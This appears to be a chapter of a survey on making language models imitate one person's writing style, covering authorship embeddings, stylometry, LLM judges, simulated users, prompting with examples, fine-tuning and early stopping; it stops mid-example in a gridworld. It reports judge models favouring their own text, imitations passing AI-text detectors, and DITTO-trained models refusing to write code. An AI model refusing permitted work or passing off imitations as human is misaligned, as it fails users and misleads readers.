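The closer the LUAR similarity is to 1, the more alike the texts are. *PersonalBench* (2026) provides reference values for a collection of blogs, where texts by the same author had an average similarity of 0.756 and texts by different authors 0.626. These two numbers can serve as the ends of a normalised scale, as the no-preference and oracle scores do for PPCM. Machine-written imitations scored below even the different-author average, so LUAR similarity may reflect both whether a machine wrote a text and whose style it resembles.

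A single text isn't enough for a reliable comparison. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports LUAR's AUC on the same kind of data. AUC is the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, so guessing would give 0.5. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with one post on each side and 0.96 with five posts combined. A test of a method on the manager's emails should therefore have it write about five drafts and score them together.

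LUAR's training rewards anything that identifies an author, including their usual topics. Its developers trained it on a wide range of authors partly to discourage reliance on topic, but *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) says that completely separating style from topic may be impossible. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) used a fine-tuned version of LUAR and found that authors with similar embeddings tended to share topics and, even more strongly, style.

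*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets, measured how well style embeddings identify authors when topic doesn't help. One version of LUAR scored 86.8 on easy verification pairs and 61.1 on hard ones, where guessing would score 50. The best style embedding on the hard pairs, CISR, scored only 65.6, although it had learned from pairs of texts by one author on different topics. No embedding was best on every task, and those that ignored topic best were worse at finding an author's other texts in a large collection.

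How well an embedding identifies authors also depends on the genre of its training data. In *Layered Insights* (2025), LUAR ranked the correct author of a piece of fan fiction in its top eight 55% of the time when trained on fan fiction, and 43% of the time when trained on Reddit posts. An embedding is therefore worth checking on the kind of text at hand. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) does this by comparing six embeddings on pairs of human texts before choosing one.

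### Stylometric profiles and AI detectors

A stylometric profile is a set of countable features, such as average sentence length or how often someone writes "but". Its advantage over an embedding is that one can see which feature a draft got wrong. The simplest comparisons use function words such as "the" and "of", which carry little of the topic. *Catch Me If You Can?* uses a much larger set of features and measures a draft's Mahalanobis distance from the author's profile:

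distance = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f holds the draft's features, μ holds the author's averages, and Σ holds how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the draft and the average. If the manager's emails average 65 words with a standard deviation of 5, an 80-word draft is 3 standard deviations away. For someone whose emails have a standard deviation of 30 words, the same 15-word gap would be 0.5 standard deviations.

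Real texts were closest to their own author's profile 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the collection. Five emails are too few for the full calculation, because the covariance matrix Σ estimated from them has no inverse if there are more than four features. One has to simplify the matrix or estimate the variation from other people's writing. Length, genre and occasion also change many of the features, so the manager's own annual report would not match a profile built from their emails.

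AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A detector can show that a draft reads like machine writing, but passing doesn't show that the draft matches a particular person's voice. Detectors may also recognise some models' writing better than others'. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, the commercial detector GPTZero correctly accepted over 99% of the human texts. It rejected nearly all of GPT-4o's imitations outside email but accepted more of those by Google's models. The study suggests that GPTZero may be tuned to OpenAI's models, in which case the difference is weak evidence of which models imitated better.

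None of these measures shows for certain whether the manager would be happy with the draft. In Baumler and colleagues' study, people's judgments differed from the results of an automatic measure.

### How far to trust a judge model

A language model can also do the authorship comparison. To evaluate their training method, DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues showed GPT-4 a text by an author and two candidate texts, and asked which candidate that author was more likely to have written. They ran every comparison with the candidates in both orders and averaged the results, because judge models tend to favour whichever text is in a particular position.

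They checked the judge on 950 pairs of human texts, in which one text was by the author and the other was by somebody else writing on the same topic. GPT-4 chose correctly 81.8% of the time. Because the topics matched, this is good evidence that it can recognise style. It also means that the reported win rates understate real differences. If the judge is right 82% of the time whichever method wrote the text, a method that is truly closer to the author in a share q of pairs will win

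0.82 × q + 0.18 × (1 − q)

of them. A method that is closer 70% of the time wins 63%, and one that is always closer wins only 82%.

Shaikh and colleagues also paired the author's real texts with texts GPT-4 had written without examples. The judge chose the human text 98.8% of the time, which they take as evidence that the judge isn't overly biased towards its own writing. This rules out a crude bias, but telling human writing from GPT-4's is easy. In the actual experiments, both candidates are usually machine-written, and there is no correct answer to check the judge against. Shaikh and colleagues used an older version of GPT-4 as the judge because the newer Turbo versions favoured their own outputs more.

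*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models rate their own text too highly. It explains that this bias is hard to measure because a model's own text may really be better. The review also covers a bias towards long answers, which would be a particular problem for a manager who writes sixty-word emails.

In PLUME, GPT-4o plays the user, judges the results and is one of the four writers, but the published scores show little sign that it favours its own writing. Given the true preference lists, GPT-4o scored 1.69 for summaries and 1.97 for emails, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from another company, scored 1.75 and 1.95. A judge's taste probably matters less when it checks for one named feature than when it chooses the better of two texts. Using a judge from a different model family is still an easy precaution, and *Theory-Grounded Evaluation*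 takes it. Its judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about traits found in the author's own texts, which provides a measure similar to PPCM for people who have no preference list.

LLM judges seem better than style embeddings for comparing drafts, but worse for recognising people. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested many measures on texts with known answers, and a GPT-4.1 judge was the most accurate, at 81.5%. Style embeddings lost 38% of their accuracy between the easiest setting and the one with machine-written texts, while judges lost 11%. But when Rivera Soto and colleagues had models search a set of human texts for more by the same author, a version of the embedding model LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. Judges can also rate qualities that can't sensibly be measured as distance from a reference text, such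 as how usable a draft is, as in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026).

### How far to trust a simulated user

A simulated user follows its list of preferences exactly, which no real person does. PLUME prompts GPT-4o to "heavily emphasize" the preferences, so a simulated user that likes ampersands uses them at every opportunity. The models being tested get the same instruction, which also makes the simulated user unusually easy to imitate.

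This makes a few examples look more informative than they would be in practice. Suppose that a simulated user who likes ampersands uses them in 99 of every 100 texts, and that other writers use them in 1 of every 100. A single text with an ampersand then multiplies the odds of the preference by 99. Each of the manager's short emails only tripled the odds, even before allowing for the phone. Real people also forget their habits, write in a hurry and change their minds.

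Studies of simulated users in other settings find similar differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks that an AI agent carries out for a user. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and gave more positive ratings than people did. The agents also succeeded more often with simulators than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap across 24 simulators, on tasks that include writing.

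Gao and colleagues ran a small check in which three people edited summaries according to a preference list they were given. The people left 77% of the summaries written from the true list unedited, and 60% of those written from CIPHER's inferred preferences, so they ranked the two in the same order as the simulated user did. Because they worked from somebody else's list, the check shows that people can stand in for GPT-4 as editors, but it doesn't test whether four written preferences are a fair model of what a person wants.

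## Putting the examples in the prompt

The quickest way to get the manager's sixth email is to paste the first five into a prompt and ask for another. This is in-context learning, and the prompt could read:

> Here are five emails I wrote, each with the situation it was for.
>
> Situation 1: asking the finance team for the March figures
>
> Email 1: (full text)
>
> (Situations and emails 2 to 5 follow in the same form.)
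>
> Write an email for situation 6 as I would write it. Match my length, layout, sentence structure, punctuation and choice of words. Do not reuse facts, names or whole sentences from the examples.
>
> Situation 6: declining Thursday's planning meeting
>
> Email 6:

The situations belong in the prompt because a two-line email says more about its writer if the occasion called for a long explanation.

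Published templates differ in how much detail they include. The one in *Catch Me If You Can?* gives the author's texts without the situations they were written for, then specifies the genre, rough length and content of the new text. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) pairs every text with its task and lists eight features to match, including paragraph structure and voice.

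### Why the method works

Nobody trains a model specifically to imitate whoever wrote five emails in a row, so it isn't obvious why it can. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that an ordinary document hangs together from beginning to end. To predict its next token well, a model has to work out from the opening what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. Given five emails by one person, the model infers the concept they share, just as it would from the first pages of a document. The probability of an output y is then an average over concepts c, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

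p(y | prompt) = Σ_c p(y | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

This is the Bayesian learner described earlier, except that nobody programmed it. A set of n examples multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by exp(n × r), where r is the average over the examples of ln(probability under the wrong concept / probability under the right concept). With the invented numbers for short sentences, r is ln(0.3 / 0.9), or about −1.1, so five emails cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 243.

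Xie and colleagues proved that, for an artificial language with a simple statistical structure, the predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. Two of their conditions matter for writing. First, ordinary documents don't join unrelated examples, so doing this in a prompt adds noise, and each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh it. Longer examples carry more information, so sixty-word emails are less likely to meet this condition. Second, the right concept must be among those in the training data. If nobody in that data shares a person's habits, the model can only infer the most similar kind of writer in it.

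In experiments with small models and artificial data, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It also depended on their order, and in some settings the models did better with no examples. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work that needs fewer assumptions and bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that produced the data and τ is the context length.

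*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested whether real models behave as the theory requires in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). The order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian learner shown five emails should give the same answer for all 120 possible orders.

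Falck and colleagues mainly tested for what statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose the model invents several more emails by the manager, adds them to the prompt and predicts again. Averaged over many such inventions, its prediction should stay the same, because it has learned nothing new about the manager. On three artificial tasks, they found violations in some settings with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short invented sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. This is another reason to keep AI drafts out of the examples, since the model may treat its own writing as new evidence about the manager.

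Newer models can follow Bayes' rule if they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the full statistics of eight invented protein classes and the results of up to six experiments, then asked how probable each class was. Without reasoning, all five models tested, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian learner did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer. But an email doesn't come with a table of likelihoods, so a model that can do this calculation may still do something else when it imitates a writer.

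*The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) summarises a rival account, in which the network can carry out a form of gradient-based learning as it processes the prompt, in effect fitting a small temporary predictor to the examples. The calculation resembles an average that gives more weight to examples similar to the new case. If the same happens with prose, the email closest to the new situation will influence the draft most.

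### Imitating everyday writers

The largest test of the plain method is *Catch Me If You Can?*, which covers 400 people who aren't famous: 150 Enron employees, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. GPT-4.1 summarised each test text. A model then had to recreate the text from its summary and five randomly chosen texts by the same person. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and each wrote over 40,000 texts. Four of them were also tested without the examples.

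The table shows GPT-4o's scores with no examples and with five. Verification is the share of drafts that the verifier attributed to the same author as the real text, and the last column is the share that the AI detector GPTZero classified as human.

| Genre | Verification | Top-five attribution | Classed as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 85% → 96% | 29% → 60% | 0.1% → 17% |
| News articles | 93% → 95% | 84% → 87% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
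| Reddit posts | 57% → 64% | 19% → 27% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Blogs | 8% → 19% | 17% → 39% | 0.1% → 0.5% |

The examples helped on almost every measure, but genre mattered far more. For emails, GPT-4o had already reached 85% on verification with shared content alone. Blogs were much harder, at 19%. The verifiers judged 91% of pairs of human blog posts correctly, so the low score is probably due more to the drafts than to the verifiers. A model can copy the fixed parts of an email, such as the greeting and the sign-off, but a blog post has fewer of these.

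The choice of model made little difference to verification. With five examples, all six models scored 96% or 97% on emails and between 17% and 21% on blogs. Scores varied more on Reddit posts, from 50% for DeepSeek-V3 to 66% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero classed 54% of Gemini's emails and 19% of its blog posts as human-written.

### How many examples, and which ones

The same study repeated the test on smaller sets of texts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, using two, four, six, eight and ten examples. Each larger set of examples included the smaller ones, and none of the four measures changed much with more examples.

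Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o gets better at recognising a writer as it sees more samples. They asked it which of two student texts a given author had written, and it was right 78% of the time with one sample by that author, 83% with three and 90% with five. The later samples therefore contain information that GPT-4o can use to recognise the author, which counts against the explanation that two texts already reveal most of what there is to learn. If the two results are comparable, the limit is in how the model writes, and supplying more examples won't remove it.

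The choice of examples had larger effects. When the researchers used only examples on the same topic as the new text, top-five attribution on Enron emails fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over the three models. It fell from 44% to 22% on blogs and from 35% to 17% on Reddit. The researchers think examples from one topic show too little of the author's stylistic range.

Random examples may have raised the attribution scores just by bringing more of the author's usual names and subjects into the draft than examples on one topic would. Accuracy on countable style features hardly changed, going from 72% to 70% on emails and staying at 83% on blogs. The result still supports varying the subjects of the manager's emails, but it doesn't show that variety improves the style.

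No setting was best on every measure. Choosing examples similar in length to the target raised attribution on emails slightly, from 69% to 71%, but lowered the style-feature score from 72% to 61%. It also led GPTZero to class more of the Reddit posts as human, 52% instead of 11%, but fewer of the emails, 24% instead of 37%. Giving the model up to 50 words from the opening of the real text made GPTZero more likely to class the continuation as human in all four genres, but lowered attribution in three of them.

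Most research on example order covers other kinds of task. According to Filbry and colleagues, earlier studies found that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, and that they are Bayesian only on average over different orders. The manager can easily check for an order effect by generating drafts with the five emails in two or three different orders. If style varies more between orders than between repeated drafts from the same order, the order is affecting the result.

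### Learning from failed drafts

If a model recognises a writer's style better than it reproduces it, its criticism might improve its own drafts. Trial-Error-Explain in-context learning, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, works this way. Applied to the manager's emails, it has these steps:

1. Take one email out of the set, and put the others in the prompt with their situations.
2. Have the model write an email for the situation of the one left out.
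3. Show the model its draft next to the manager's real email. It explains how the two differ in style, suggests specific edits and says whether the draft is consistent with the manager's writing.
4. If the draft is inconsistent, store it with the explanation beside the real email, labelled as a failure. If it is consistent, discard it.
5. Move to the next email. The prompt now includes the failures and explanations collected so far.
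6. Go through the whole set several times. At intervals, test the current prompt on texts kept aside for the purpose, and keep the version that does best.

The final prompt might include a note that one failed draft opened with a pleasantry and ran to 140 words, while the manager's email opened with the request and was 62 words long. All the extra computation happens in advance, so writing a new email takes a single call to the model.

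Cho and colleagues tested the method on ten journalists and ten students who wrote emails and essays about controversial topics. Each person supplied seven texts for the prompt, two for choosing the best version and three for testing. GPT-4o compared each draft with the author's real text and chose the one closer in style to five other samples by that author. The percentages are the share of comparisons that the draft won, so 50% would mean that GPT-4o could not tell the two apart.

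| Method | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, news | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.5% | 6% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Examples only | 21% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Examples, with a style analysis first | 12% | 21.5% | 44% | 51% |
| Trial-Error-Explain | 31% | 28% | 54.5% | 57% |

Most of the improvement over no examples comes from the examples themselves. The failed drafts and explanations add between 2.5 and 11 points. Asking the model to analyse the examples before writing did not reliably help, and it made GPT-4o's results worse. Another method searched for the best general instruction to put in the prompt, but its output never won a comparison with a real text. The instructions it produced, such as using rhetorical devices and simple sentences, were sensible but less useful than examples of the author's writing.

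The explanations matter more than the failed drafts. On the student texts, removing only the explanations lowered GPT-4o's score from 31% to 23.5% and Claude's from 54.5% to 46%, erasing about three-quarters of the gain over plain examples. Choosing the best version of the prompt mattered just as much for GPT-4o, which scored 22.5% without that step, barely above the 21% for plain examples. Because a GPT-4o judge both chose the version and scored the result, some of GPT-4o's gain may come from fitting the prompt to that judge.

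For the test, Cho and colleagues picked the people whose writing the judge recognised most reliably, so someone with a less consistent style might gain less. They also suspect that some of the news articles were in Claude's training data, which would explain why its articles beat the journalists' own even with plain examples.

A finished prompt works only for the model that produced it. When GPT-4o used the prompt built with Claude, it scored 18.3%, below its score with plain examples. Each model makes its own mistakes, and warnings about another model's mistakes seem to act as noise. Anyone who switches models should therefore rebuild the prompt. Two small models, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, gained nothing in preliminary trials. They kept writing in the style of the texts labelled as failures, apparently because they couldn't keep the good and bad examples apart in a long prompt.

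### Choosing from a longer history

With only five emails, the manager can put them all in the prompt. A sent folder may hold thousands, and the usual way to choose among them is retrieval. A program ranks past texts by their similarity to the new task and puts a fixed number of the top ones in the prompt. It can measure similarity by comparing the words themselves, as the long-established method BM25 does, or by comparing embeddings.

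Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, object to the fixed number. Their method, ENOUGH, begins with 20 retrieved records and an empty list. At each step, a small controller network either adds one record to the list or stops, with a maximum of ten. To train the controller, a program tries many ordered lists S on past cases where the person's real text is known, and scores each one:

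J(S) = g(S) + β × p(S) − λ × c(S)

The first term, g, is how much the list raises the language model's log-probability of the person's real text. The second, p, is how much more the person's own records help than similar records by other people. The third, c, is the number of tokens the list uses. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.4 and λ to 0.1. The controller learns to predict the best score it can reach by adding each record, and stops when it predicts that no addition will beat the current list.

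ENOUGH did better than eight rival methods on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark of personal histories, using the generators Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the gains in writing were small. With Qwen3.5-9B, its word overlap with the person's real text (ROUGE-1) was 19.9 for news headlines, compared with 19.4 for the best rival. The scores were 48.2 and 47.5 for academic titles, and 53.0 and 51.9 for paraphrased tweets. These texts are very short, and word overlap depends on content at least as much as on style.

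The more useful finding is about fixed numbers of records. Quality here combines all six tasks, three of which involve choosing a label or rating. Harm is the share of cases that came out worse than with no records. The generator is Qwen3.5-9B.

| Records in the prompt | Quality | Harm | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 97.6 | 13% | 200 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 19% | 560 |
| 5 | 98.7 | 23% | 918 |
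| 10 | 97.9 | 32% | 1,755 |

Average quality peaked at five records, but almost a quarter of cases had worse output with five than with none. Adding one more record after the controller had decided to stop improved the output in 18% of cases and worsened it in 17%. Adding three improved it in 10% and worsened it in 36%.

Liu and colleagues also replaced each person's records with other people's records on similar content. The gain in log-probability fell from 0.041 per token to 0.024, so nearly 60% of the benefit didn't depend on whose records they were. Any decent headline, for example, shows a model what a headline looks like. *Catch Me If You Can?* compared five examples with none, which can't separate this general benefit from learning about the person. A stricter test would compare the manager's five emails with five by a colleague about the same subjects.

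Training the controller takes thousands of cases from other people, so ENOUGH suits a company with many users better than one manager. Someone choosing examples by hand could start with about five varied emails and add another only if it shows something new.

### How failure shows

The most common sign that the examples haven't worked is a generic tone. In one case from Cho and colleagues, a student argued that a school had not invaded anyone's privacy by acting on a Myspace post. The student asked blunt rhetorical questions and signed off with "Thanks for your time." With examples of the student's writing in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote "I hold the firm belief" and ended with "Thank you for your inquiry." Across the student texts, GPT-4o used "additionally" and "therefore" significantly more often with plain examples than with Trial-Error-Explain. Trial-Error-Explain produced more phrases like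 "so why" and "honestly".

Newer models have not solved this. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because their style was unusually consistent. Each prompt contained three of a person's reviews and a request for one about a different kind of product. A draft succeeded if its LUAR embedding was close enough to those of the person's reviews to pass for the same author's work. The success rate was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2. LUAR's sensitivity to machine writing may partly explain these low rates.

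Classifiers can still detect imitations by later models. In *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), classifiers trained on LUAR embeddings distinguished human texts from imitations with an AUC of 0.952 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.931 for GPT-5.5. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.880 for GPT-5.5, so it accounts for much of the detectable difference. Length, at least, is easy to fix by stating a word count or cutting the draft.

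Gemini did best in the review test, but it copied heavily from the examples. In the 200 reviews it wrote from a simple prompt, 743 sentences exactly matched a sentence in the examples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". The reviewers repeated themselves much less, with only 58 exact matches in total between two sets of each person's own reviews. A more detailed prompt with a strong warning against copying reduced Gemini's matches only to 690. The other five models had between 1 and 47 matches, so they failed in other ways.

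Embeddings and judge models can give high scores to copied sentences, so it helps to search each draft for long runs of words that also appear in the examples. Some repetition is right, since the manager ends every email with the same initial. A repeated phrase is probably a habit if it appears in four of the five emails, but a distinctive sentence found in only one was probably copied.

Copied topics are harder to catch. A draft declining Thursday's meeting might mention the March figures because an example did, or give a reason that applied to some other occasion. Such a draft can score well on attribution, since the manager often writes about budgets. The simplest check is to list every name, date, number and reason in the draft and cross out those the new situation supplies. Anything left was copied from the examples or made up by the model, and the manager should remove it before sending.

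## Training on the examples and stopping early

A model with five emails in its prompt still has the weights that make it write "additionally" and "I hope this finds you well". Training on the emails changes those weights. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which gives the model each situation and adjusts its weights until it assigns a high probability to the email the manager sent.

### What behavioural cloning minimises

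In robotics, behavioural cloning starts from recordings of what a demonstrator saw and did at each moment, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. In writing, the observation is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. For an email y with tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −[log π_θ(y_1 | x) + log π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log π_θ(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})]

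The sum in brackets equals log π_θ(y | x), so the sum of L over the five emails is the supervised fine-tuning objective with its sign reversed. Minimising one maximises the other, so fine-tuning on the manager's emails is behavioural cloning.

Researchers usually report the loss per token. If an email begins with "Need" and the ordinary model gives that word a probability of 2%, the word adds −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 40%, the word adds only about 0.9. Most of the loss comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Some of these reflect the writer's habits, such as opening with "Need", and others reflect facts, such as a colleague's surname. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two, which causes problems later.

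### Errors that build on each other

During training, the model predicts each token from the manager's own preceding words. When it writes a draft, it has only its own words to go on. Suppose the trained model picks an unsuitable token with probability ε whenever everything before it is the manager's. If these slips had no consequences, an email of T tokens would contain εT of them on average. But after a slip, the model is continuing a text unlike any it trained on, and in the worst case every later token is unsuitable too. A first slip at token t then spoils up to T − t + 1 tokens, and the expected total is at most

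ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

If ε is 1% and an email is 80 tokens long, that is 32 unsuitable tokens instead of 0.8, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the 32. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound that grows with the square of the length.

In a draft for the manager, the slip might be an opening "I hope". None of the five emails shows what the manager writes after "I hope", so the model continues as it usually would, with a full pleasantry and then a long explanation. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, gradually passing control from the demonstrator to the learner. They tested it on two video games, Super Tux Kart and Mario Bros. For emails, the manager would have to help write draft after draft, which is much more work than handing over five finished emails.

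Later theory is more encouraging about the log-loss used here, because this loss scores the text as a whole. Suppose that training picks whichever of N candidate models makes the n demonstrations most probable, and that one candidate writes exactly as the person does. Compare the chosen model's distribution over whole texts with the person's, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. With probability 1 − δ, the distance is at most

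2 × ln(N/δ) / n

This bound depends on the number of texts but not on their length. With only 100 candidates and δ at 10%, five emails give a bound of 2.8, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 2. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take almost 140 emails.

The guarantee also requires one candidate to match the person exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where none does. The error relative to the best candidate's can then grow in proportion to the length of the text, and efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better in the worst case, according to the paper. It leaves open whether access to the demonstrator would help. We can infer little about any particular email from a worst-case result, but it is a reason to expect more drift in a ten-page report than in sixty words.

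### How easily a model memorises five emails

Five emails of about 65 words each contain a little over 400 tokens. In a model with seven billion weights, a single weight matrix may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million adjustable numbers. The model can therefore overfit, bringing the training loss close to zero by storing the emails word for word. In the extreme case, a request to decline Thursday's meeting reproduces the training email that asks the finance team for the March figures. Long before that, the model may start putting a phrase from one email into every draft.

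The usual remedies limit how far the weights can move. One can make few updates, or make each one small by setting a low learning rate, the number that scales every change to the weights. LoRA, the small add-on to the weights, restricts the kind of change instead. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W. Even for this one matrix, that is about 300 numbers per token in the five emails, so LoRA doesn't prevent memorisation. Shaikh and colleagues trained all the weights for a handful of authors and saw no significant difference from LoRA.

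The adapter's advantages are that it takes little compute and can be switched off. Models that Shaikh and colleagues trained with DITTO sometimes refused to write code, but leaving out the adapter for programming requests eliminated the problem.

Published settings vary a lot. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model for each of 50 authors per task as a baseline for their own method. The table compares their settings with those for DITTO's fine-tuning stage.

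| Setting | Shaikh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per author | 7 | up to 50 |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 8 |
| Texts per update | 4 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| When training ends | training loss near 1.00 | after 40 passes through the texts |

Forty passes over 50 texts, at 32 texts per update, comes to only about 62 updates, so the risk of overfitting is lower than the number of passes suggests. The two teams' learning rates differ by a factor of 33, so there is no standard value to copy. Both teams chose theirs by trying several. Shaikh and colleagues tested them on one randomly chosen author from each collection, and Zhang and colleagues on a separate group of authors. The manager's five emails are too few for such a search, so settings that work on several other people's emails are a reasonable place to start.

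Repeating the same texts may do less harm than expected. Zhang and colleagues trained models to write titles for an author's papers and varied the number of texts multiplied by the number of passes. Performance rose with this product, and they noticed no difference between a small set repeated many times and a larger set repeated less. A product of 2,000 could mean 20 titles for 100 passes or 63 titles for 32. However, they scored the titles by word overlap with the real ones, which might not reveal whether a model had begun to recycle an author's phrases.

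The wording of the training prompts also affects what the model memorises. If the prompt for an email is just "write to the finance team", the model can make "March" more probable only by storing it in the weights. If the prompt mentions the March figures and the Friday deadline, the model can copy these from the prompt, and more of the remaining loss comes from the manager's phrasing. It therefore helps to describe each situation fairly fully, including names and dates.

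### When to stop

The loss on the training emails keeps falling as long as training continues. The loss on an unseen email by the same person usually falls at first, then rises as the model begins to memorise the training emails. Early stopping means trying to end training near this turning point, and there are two common ways to guess where it is.

One way to decide when to stop training is to hold out one of the five emails. The program trains on the other four, saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass through them, and measures each checkpoint's loss on the held-out email. It keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

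The trouble is that one email is a very noisy test. Suppose checkpoint A is better than checkpoint B for this manager, with a loss that is 0.05 lower on average over all the emails they might write. On individual emails the difference varies, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the probability that a single held-out email favours B is

Φ(−0.05 / 0.10) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%

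where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Averaging over four held-out emails halves the standard deviation to 0.05, and the probability of choosing B falls to Φ(−1) ≈ 16%. But only one of the five emails is then left for training. Getting the risk down to 5% would take 11 held-out emails, more than the manager supplied in the first place. A real run also has more than two checkpoints to choose from, which gives luck more opportunities.

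Rotating the held-out email helps. One trains the model five times, leaving out a different email each time, and finds the number of updates that gives the lowest average loss on the emails left out. A final run trains on all five emails for that number of updates. The risk of preferring B would be 13% if the five comparisons were independent, but they aren't quite, because the runs share most of their training texts. The extra computation is modest, since Shaikh and colleagues report that fine-tuning on seven texts took about two minutes on one data-centre GPU.

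The other rule uses no held-out examples and ends training when the training loss reaches a fixed value. In DITTO's first stage, Shaikh and colleagues stop when the loss on a batch of texts approaches 1.00. At that point the model gives the author's tokens a typical probability of e^−1, or about 37%, whereas a model that had memorised the texts would give them nearly 100%. They chose a loss of 1.00 to avoid overfitting before a second stage of training, which uses comparisons. It may not be the best stopping point without a second stage.

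A fixed value also does not adjust for how predictable the texts are before training. A very formulaic email might start with a loss of 1.2, so training would stop almost at once. A blog post full of slang and names might start at 3.5 and reach 1.00 only after the model had memorised much of it.

Both rules use the loss to estimate the quality of the output, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better output. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) trained agents to predict the actions of human players. Contrary to their expectations, the agents didn't improve steadily. An agent's average reward could be 9.5 or 13.1 depending on when they stopped training, and it didn't improve consistently after two million updates. They identified the peak afterwards, and most differences between neighbouring checkpoints were not statistically significant,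 so the gain from stopping at the right time may be smaller than this difference. Still, their agents learned from far more data than any writer's samples, so a larger dataset doesn't remove the problem. Kanervisto and colleagues could detect it only because they had the agents play 200 games at each checkpoint.

The equivalent for writing is to read some drafts. With the manager's five emails, one could proceed as follows:

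1. Collect emails by several other people, train on about five from each, and note how many updates give the lowest loss on their remaining emails.
2. Train on all five of the manager's emails, saving checkpoints at half that number of updates, at that number, and at one and a half times that number.
3. Have each checkpoint write the same two or three new emails. Discard any checkpoint that reuses whole sentences or facts from the training emails.
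4. Let the manager choose among the remaining checkpoints without knowing which is which.

This uses other people's emails to estimate the turning point, and leaves all five of the manager's for training.

### A failure in a gridworld

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested behavioural cloning with early stopping when they introduced PREDICT, their method of inferring written preferences, in October 2024. The test took place in PICK UP, a simulated 5-by-5 grid with seven objects of random shapes and colours in random places. Each simulated user likes one shape and one colour and dislikes one of each. The user walks to a goal, collecting liked objects and avoiding disliked ones. Every collected object scores +1 for each liked attribute and −1 for each disliked one, and the total is called the return. The learners never see these scores.

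In one example, the user likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares. They collect a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon, which scores nothing, for a return of 2. Users pick up neutral objects that lie on their shortest path, but the written record doesn't include the path, so a learner can't tell whether this user likes green.

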